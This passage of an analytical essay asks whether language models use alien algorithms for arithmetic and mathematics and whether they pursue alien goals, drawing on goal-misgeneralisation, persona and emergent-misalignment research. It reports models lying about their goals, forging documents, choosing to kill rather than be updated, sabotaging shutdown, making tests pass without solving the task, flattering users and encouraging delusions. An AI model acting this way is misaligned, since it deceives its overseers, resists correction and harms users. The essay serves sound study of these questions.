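For language models, this sign works even less well. A model passes every token through the same layers, so if the answer is a single token, 2 plus 3 takes as much computation as 36 plus 59. In a person, equal effort on both problems would suggest recall from memory, but in a model it follows from the design. We could instead check whether accuracy falls as the numbers get larger. But larger numbers are also rarer in training text, so, as in psychologists' studies of adults, we couldn't tell whether a drop came from needing more steps or from less training on such problems.

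Researchers can also occupy part of the mind with a second task and see whether the arithmetic suffers. In 2012 Michael Frank and David Barner found that a simultaneous verbal task disrupted trained users of the mental abacus much less than it disrupted untrained people, which is good evidence that the abacus users did not rely on inner speech. This kind of test shows which mental resources a method needs, but not the order of its steps. The equivalent for a network is to switch off one component at a time, which is far more precise.

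A machine may differ from people on one of these signs for reasons other than a different algorithm, and it may match them on every sign while using steps that no person uses. The best evidence would come from several signs that could each mislead for a different reason. Suppose a model's errors, its response to interference and the effect of problem size all fitted the two-path method, and no group of people, including abacus users, showed the same combination. This would be fairly strong evidence of an alien algorithm for addition, even without a circuit diagram of the brain.

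### Unlike ours, or not general?

A network with a general method for addition can add, whether or not any person would do it that way. Some people argue that a model that adds in an inhuman way can't really add, a view that Millière and Rathkopf criticise as mechanistic chauvinism. A model that looked up every sum in a table would lack the ability to add, but that is because its method is too narrow to handle sums missing from the table, not because the method is strange.

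Millière and Rathkopf argue that a machine can have human abilities without working like us, though those abilities are a good place to start looking. This is their answer to the objection that we should measure models by human standards because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learned from human text. Their answer seems right when we are asking whether a model can add. But to judge whether its algorithm is alien, we have to compare it with people, which isn't chauvinistic as long as we don't take "alien" to mean "fake".

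It can also be a mistake to infer a human-like procedure from correct answers. *Addition in Four Movements* suggests that a model able to add any numbers correctly is probably doing something like the human procedure. The rotating network is a counterexample, at least for the 113 numbers it works with, because it handles sums it has never seen using steps that are nothing like ours.

Researchers have to test a method on new cases to find out whether it is general, but they don't need to compare it with people. Part of Haiku's method for addition is not tied to questions that look like arithmetic. The internal features that handle "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" also became active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, the model had to work out that volume 36 of a journal came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced these features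 with the ones for two numbers ending in 9, the model changed the year to 1998.

*Addition in Four Movements* cites tests in which models that were good at ordinary addition did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, or gave different answers when the two numbers were swapped. These failures are evidence that the models lack a general method for addition, but not that their method is alien, since a child who had memorized sums without understanding them would have the same trouble.

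### A surprising answer from an unknown process

A machine that finds something people have missed for decades may not have looked for it in an inhuman way. A recent example concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a rule measures how much it stretches or shrinks the space around a point. If this is the same non-zero number everywhere, points that are close together always end up in different places. The conjecture said that points far apart must then end up in different places too.

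In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a rule for three numbers that breaks the conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the rule by computer. They report that Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew for raising the question and gave Claude Fable, an AI system, credit for work that led to the rule. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the rule sends three different points to the same place:

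(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all become (−1/4, 0, 0)

Readers can check part of this themselves. The last of the three results, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, is 0 at all three points. Every term is 0 at the first point, the second gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and the third gives −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0.

The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that anyone would be highly unlikely to find one by brute force. For the determinant to be constant, more than a thousand terms have to cancel, far more than one would expect given the number of free coefficients.

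Mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation. The rule is closely related to multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors. Any one of them can serve as the linear expression, with the other two forming the quadratic, so there are three ways to get the same cubic, which is why three points end up in one place. Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for one remaining step, but a short calculation confirms it.

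This explains why the rule works, but not how Fable found it. Fable may have started from the same geometry, rearranged formulas until something cancelled, or combined the two in a way no mathematician would. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI didn't explain its answer. They show that simple properties account for which terms appear in the rule, but not for the numbers in front of them.

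Tao's remark about brute force is, if anything, evidence against the most obvious inhuman method, a blind search through millions of possibilities like a conventional chess program's, but it doesn't show whether Fable's method was human-like. People's failure to find the rule doesn't settle this either, because a system using ordinary methods might have succeeded by trying for much longer than they did. A record of what Fable tried and discarded would be better evidence, although researchers would have to check any explanation Fable gave against its internal states, as they did with Haiku's claim to have carried the 1.

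## Evidence for alien goals

A taxi driver who misses a turn has probably misread a sign, and the mistake is almost no evidence of where the driver wants to go. But suppose that for weeks the driver's wrong turns always lead past the same café. The driver finds another way there when roadworks close the usual street, and keeps making the detours even though they lose fares, however passengers word the destination. A goal would then explain the wrong turns much better than bad eyesight does.

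A miscounted letter or a misread picture is little evidence of an alien goal. A system with the goal of helping its user and a system with some bizarre goal would both miscount the r's in "strawberry" if neither received the individual letters, so the error barely helps to tell them apart (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The evidence is stronger when a system competently reaches the same outcome by different means, however the request is worded and even when it has to give something up. Even then the goal may be an ordinary one, just as a driver who keeps finding ways to reach the same café may be in love with someone who works there. To establish that a machine has an alien goal, one has to show both that it has the goal and that the goal lies outside the human range.

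### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The program still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

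Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The program kept its abilities in the new levels but pursued something other than what its training had rewarded. If it had kept falling into lava, that would have been a failure of ability.

The training levels never separated "get the coin" from "go right". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two goals start out equally probable, and that a program with either goal has a 0.3 probability of taking a given path through a training level. The odds stay even however many such paths the program takes. Then the program runs straight past a coin. If running past it has a probability of 0.3 under "go right" and 0.02 under "get the coin", the odds become 15 to 1 in favor of "go right", a probability of about 94%.

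There is also the possibility that the program has no goal and just follows a fixed routine, as a wind-up toy does. In the formal definition by Langosco and colleagues, a program that earns little reward in the new setting has misgeneralised its goal only if, on average,

P(path | an agent with some goal) > P(path | a device with some fixed routine)

Each side averages over all the goals or routines that the researchers consider. They could calculate this only for a small artificial world, not for CoinRun. In CoinRun, the two are hard to tell apart. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained program got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a routine that chose at random between ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The difference may exist only because the trained program had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The trained program also got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with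 the coin in view behind it, so describing its behavior as pursuing a goal is an overstatement.

The tendency came from the range of training inputs. It passes the repair test, because changing only the training data largely removes it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the program went for the coin much more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for a program to find them anywhere.

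Ambiguous training explains why the program could learn the wrong goal, but not why it learned that particular one. Langosco and colleagues also trained a program to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Children who learn a new word for an object usually extend it to things of the same shape, not the same colour, so a child might have chosen the line. To find out whether machines resolve such ambiguity in a non-human way, researchers would have to give people the same training without telling them the aim. People might well do what the program did in the coin game, because players of such games usually finish a level by running right.

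In a third game, the program earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When they later became plentiful, the program routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, which gained it nothing. People who keep saving money long after they have enough behave similarly. So training can produce an unintended goal that is still familiar in humans.

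### Drives that nobody intended

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that something similar happens to language models on a much larger scale. Evolution in effect trained people to pass on their genes, but people invented birth control as soon as they could. According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a chatbot may have a complicated mix of strange drives that lead to helpful behavior in ordinary conditions but not in others. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look at unusual cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and forged legal documents. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic wrote, nine out of ten models chose to kill a person rather than be updated, or at least acted out that choice. Grok 3 called itself "MechaHitler", an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering, and several chatbots encouraged their users' delusions.

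Yudkowsky and Soares say this list looks just like what a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on it is distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person and wildly antisemitic. One reader of their essay answered that driving people to suicide or killing for self-preservation is a somewhat alien kind of evil, which many people find incomprehensible. But a motive that real people have acted on can't be outside the human range, however repellent it is. The list may still be good evidence that the models are dangerous.

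Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and one user reported that it apologised when caught and then did it again. This might have nothing to do with villainy. In most of the model's training tasks, passing the tests and writing correct code probably earned the same reward, just as running right and reaching the coin did.

When asked in the abstract, models explain that feeding a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, yet some do it six hours into a conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that a model may lose access to what it knows in such a long exchange, but they also suggest it may be steering towards something else, such as a certain upbeat cadence in the user's replies. A drive towards upbeat replies would be alien. But people also act against their own advice, as doctors who smoke do, and we can't tell from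 the conversations which explanation is right. Researchers could test for such a drive with simulated users who cheer up only when the model contradicts them. If the model is steering towards cheerful replies, it should start to contradict them more.

Critics also dispute the comparison with evolution. Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing of what a person learns in a lifetime, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network directly. Another critic, who works on AI alignment, argues that evolution could not have made our ancestors want genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. It could only make sugar and fat rewarding, so people who tried ice cream came to want more of it. On this account, developers can avoid a similar surprise by not rewarding an AI for bad actions. The critic admits that this is hard, because the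 reward often comes from a second trained network whose exact standards nobody knows.

The same critic argues that training data shape a mind more than the details of the learning process do. Nearly all large training sets consist mainly of human text, so the AIs people are likely to build should be far more humanlike than most conceivable minds.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we predict what an angry friend will do partly by letting ourselves feel a little angry, which works because our brains are built alike. A language model starts out nothing like the people it has to predict, so it can't use itself as a template and must find another method. Like their example of the actress, this argument gives us more reason to doubt that a model writing angry text is angry than to expect it to have strange goals. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith notes that models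 learn what people mean by "honesty" and "harmlessness" early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives, but accepts that a system can fully understand honesty without being motivated by it.

Carlsmith also objects that people worried about AI tend to leave out the cases where chatbots behave well in unfamiliar situations. If strange behaviour in such situations counts as evidence that a chatbot's motives are alien, then good behaviour in them should count against this. Even so, Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that the models' motives would turn out to be strange if we understood them, and gets a "creepy" impression of an alien mind from some of the models' reasoning that researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have recorded.

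### A character, or something behind it

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published through Anthropic, suggests that a chatbot's motives should be mostly familiar. On this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters because predicting the next line of a novel or a forum thread requires working out what the people in it believe and want. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character the user talks to. We can then predict the chatbot's behaviour from the Assistant's traits, much as we would for a character in a story. Marks, Lindsey and Olah expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment.

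Some chatbots report having hunger pangs or ex-wives, perhaps because most of the characters in their training text are human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

Learning from human writing can explain why a model states a goal that looks alien. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Hardly any human has that as their main goal, but it is the stock example of a mad goal in human writing about AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged it. A model with no interest in paperclips could easily have written the same sentence. To show that Claude had the goal, researchers would have to see it steering towards paperclips when nobody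 had brought up secret goals.

Marks and colleagues compare a model's odd errors to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may want the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. The error would suggest that the author was doing something besides portraying the character only if the number served some other purpose, such as sending the reader a coded message. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" most likely lacks the ability to count them. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any inhuman behaviour can be attributed to an inability to portray the character. To support the explanation, someone has to identify the missing ability and show that the behaviour changes once the model has it.

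In the shoggoth view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, the network is an agent playing the part of the Assistant. Such an agent might stop playing the part in an unusual enough situation. In the opposite view, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the simulated Assistant has goals.

Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, which they call the router. Suppose developers train a chatbot to keep users engaged, and the network learns a simple mechanism that switches to a different character whenever a user seems bored. Each character would be human-like and none would care about engagement, but the system as a whole would steer towards it. A chatbot that collects exclamation marks could work the same way, so a system could have an alien goal without containing an alien agent.

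Marks and colleagues' main argument for the Assistant is that once a network can simulate people who pursue goals, reusing that ability is easier than developing a new kind of agent from scratch, just as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. But training can produce agents from scratch. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so any goals it has can't come from human characters. Marks and colleagues therefore think their account may fit less well as developers extend the later stages of training, although they did not notice this happening in 2025.

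*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that a human-like character might not develop as a human would if it became far more intelligent, and could end up with values that no person would arrive at. If so, even strong evidence that today's assistants have human-like motives would be weak evidence about the motives of their successors.

### From villainous answers to villainous goals

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers often describe a model's intentions when they have only recorded its outputs. They distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate in a certain test. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has some effect in realistic use, such as misleading people. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, which requires experiments that change the suspected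 cause and rule out others. A study can provide causal evidence without functional evidence. A claim about a model's goals is a claim about causes, so behavioural evidence alone can't support it.

Researchers reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when told to allow it, and interpreted this as self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. The sabotage depended too much on the wording of the instructions to establish that the models had a goal of staying switched on.

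The best-known evidence about human-like motives is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When asked to name historical figures for a dinner party, it chose leading Nazis. On a wider set of questions the rate was about 6%. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to use in a computer security class.

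The persona account fits this well. Someone who secretly plants flaws in a customer's program is probably unpleasant in other ways too, whereas someone who writes a flawed program for a class is being helpful. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. We would expect these results if training on a text makes a model more like the sort of person who would write it. It is hard to see why a mind with alien drives would produce exactly the same results.

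Gupta and colleagues question these rates. When they rescored one set of answers using different language models as judges and slightly different cut-offs, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmless but unusual material. Of its coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. Part of the effect may therefore come from any unusual training that weakens a model's earlier safety training. We can't simply subtract these figures from Betley's 20%, because the models and the scoring differed.

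Weakened safety training would make a model less restrained, but it would not make the model answer as if it were the 1880s. There is also causal evidence that the model adopts a character. Wang and colleagues found a feature inside GPT-4o that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. But such a feature may not represent what it seems to. Gupta and colleagues tested two deception detectors that rely on a model's internal states and found that they often flagged harmless sarcasm, or an actor rehearsing a dishonest line.

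Emergent misalignment is behavioural evidence that a model gives villainous answers and causal evidence that a human-like feature helps to produce them. It is hardly any evidence that the model has a villainous goal, because the model can praise Nazis in an answer about an imaginary dinner without giving anything up or achieving anything. An actor could keep giving such answers without sharing the goals of the character.

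### Exchange rates between lives

A more direct approach is to ask models what they prefer. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then gave each outcome a score so that the scores predicted the choices. *Your AI Hates You*, a commentary on the study, reports that the models' preferences were consistent and structured, and formed more coherent value systems in larger models. The models also valued human lives unequally. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life.

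Such exchange rates can be much more dramatic than the preferences behind them. Suppose that the score for saving N people is

score = a × ln N + b

where b depends on the nationality and a measures how much the number of people matters. If b is higher by 0.23 for Japanese people, saving one of them gets the same score as saving N Americans when ln N = 0.23 / a. With a = 1, N is about 1.3. With a = 0.1, it is about 10. The preference for one nationality is equally slight in both cases, but in the second the model pays little attention to numbers, and this turns a slight preference into a shocking exchange rate.

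People are also surprisingly insensitive to numbers. In the early 1990s, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If the same people had been willing to pay a few dollars more for ducks than for geese, someone could have calculated from their answers that they would sacrifice thousands of geese for one duck.

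Another objection is that forced choices are unstable. A model that has to pick A or B will pick one even if it is indifferent, and something irrelevant may determine which. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 being asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It reasoned that the statement was true but began its answer with "No", then two lines later apologised and said the statement was true. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple questions about arithmetic. In questions about lives, biases of this kind could be mistaken for values. Researchers could check by rewording the choices, reversing them ("Which outcome is worse?") and allowing "neither" as an answer. An exchange rate that held up under all these checks would be good behavioural evidence of a stable preference.

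The model's answers to forced choices would still not be evidence of a goal, because the model only states what it would choose. They also would not show that the preference is alien. People often care more about compatriots than about foreigners, and in a huge 2018 online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, people in different parts of the world disagreed about how much youth or social status should matter. To test whether the model's preference is alien, researchers should put the same forced choices to a large group of people, calculate each person's exchange rate, and see where the model's rate falls among them.

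### How far trained preferences carry over

If an assistant's preferences are more than a way of answering questions, they should also show up when nobody asks about them. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then give the model a dice problem if it lands heads or make it help with a mass poisoning if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

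The experiment was repeated with 50 combinations of tasks that the model was known to like and dislike, and the sides of the coin were swapped so that a preference for the word "heads" could not explain the result. The model still gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome it preferred. Before its later training, the same network had typically given both outcomes a probability of about 50%. This comparison is causal evidence that the later training produced the effect, even though that training was about the Assistant's replies and not about what users write.

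Other habits carried over less. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markings of a chat, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file instead of writing a poem. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when it had to continue a document with instructions for making anthrax.

Supporters of the shoggoth view could say that the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues mention a more mundane possibility, that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the network writes. People do something similar when they predict that their own team will win. In either case, an aversion to mass poisoning is a very human preference, so if there is an agent behind the Assistant, this experiment suggests it is rather like the Assistant.

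### Which people to compare with

Human motives vary widely. Some members of the forum r/counting, whose usernames became glitch tokens, have spent years posting one number after another. If a chatbot spent its spare time this way, people would surely list the drive as alien. As with the patient who couldn't recognise a glove, whether such people belong in the human baseline depends on the claim. For predicting what an office assistant will do, the motives of ordinary office workers are a better guide than those of Hitler or r/counting's most dedicated members.

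Fictional characters complicate matters, because language models learn from them too. A model that imitated a murderous robot from a film would have a motive that no person has had, but that people invented and understand. Pierucci and colleagues similarly distinguish between xeno-representations and goals that differ from ours, since we can usually describe such goals easily. The exclamation marks are an example of an alien goal that is easy to understand.

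Some alien motives would be welcome. Marks and colleagues would like an assistant to be comfortable with being turned off or modified, and with having no lasting memory. Very few people would be comfortable with these things, so if developers succeeded in training such an assistant, it would fall outside the human range in these respects and be safer as a result.

Carlsmith argues that safe motives don't have to be especially human-like. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's argument works best for an AI that pursues some long-term outcome as hard as it can, and that such an AI would be dangerous even if its goal were human-like but slightly wrong. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain actions. A person who won't lie, for example, asks whether a statement would be a lie and, if so, doesn't make it, even to prevent five later lies. Strange drives could support a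 similar refusal, provided it holds in the situations the AI actually meets. Similarly, image classifiers are useful even though adversarial images fool them.

Carlsmith sees two difficulties. We want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money, but an AI that refuses to break the law will sometimes make less money. And the stranger an AI's drives are, the harder it is for people to predict what it will do in an untested situation.

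### Observations that would separate the positions

A single well-documented drive towards something that neither people nor fictional characters want would strongly support Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. The model would have to keep pursuing it when researchers reworded the task, find new means when they blocked the old ones, and give up something for it, such as good ratings. Carlsmith notes that the bad behaviour seen so far mostly serves goals that people readily understand, such as completing a task, being helpful or staying in operation. Researchers could also test the theory by training two models in the same way. If drives are as unpredictable as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the models could end up with quite different ones. If their critics are right, both models should develop much the same drives, and people who had studied the training data should be able to predict them.

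The persona account's predictions are easy to test. Researchers could show people new training examples, ask them what sort of person would write such things and how that person would behave elsewhere, and then train a model on the examples. The account gains support if these guesses predict the model's behaviour better than guesses based only on how unusual the examples are. If models keep changing in ways that no character description would have suggested, that is evidence against it.

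Researchers could look for an agent behind the character by varying the character. Marks and colleagues imagine an actor who has Hamlet demand higher pay for actors. If a model plays a pirate, a nurse and a chess coach, and all three keep steering the conversation towards the same unrelated outcome, that would be real evidence for an agent behind them. If each character has its own goals and nothing else carries over, the model is better described as an operating system that runs the characters. Researchers could detect a router by looking at when it changes roles, since the changes would serve an outcome that none of the characters cares about.

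There may also be no goal to find. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a January 2026 study from Anthropic, examines whether failing systems pursue goals that nobody intended or take nonsensical actions that further no goal. One way to tell is to give a model the same task many times and compare its failures. Failures that lead to a different outcome each time suggest that the model is not pursuing a goal.
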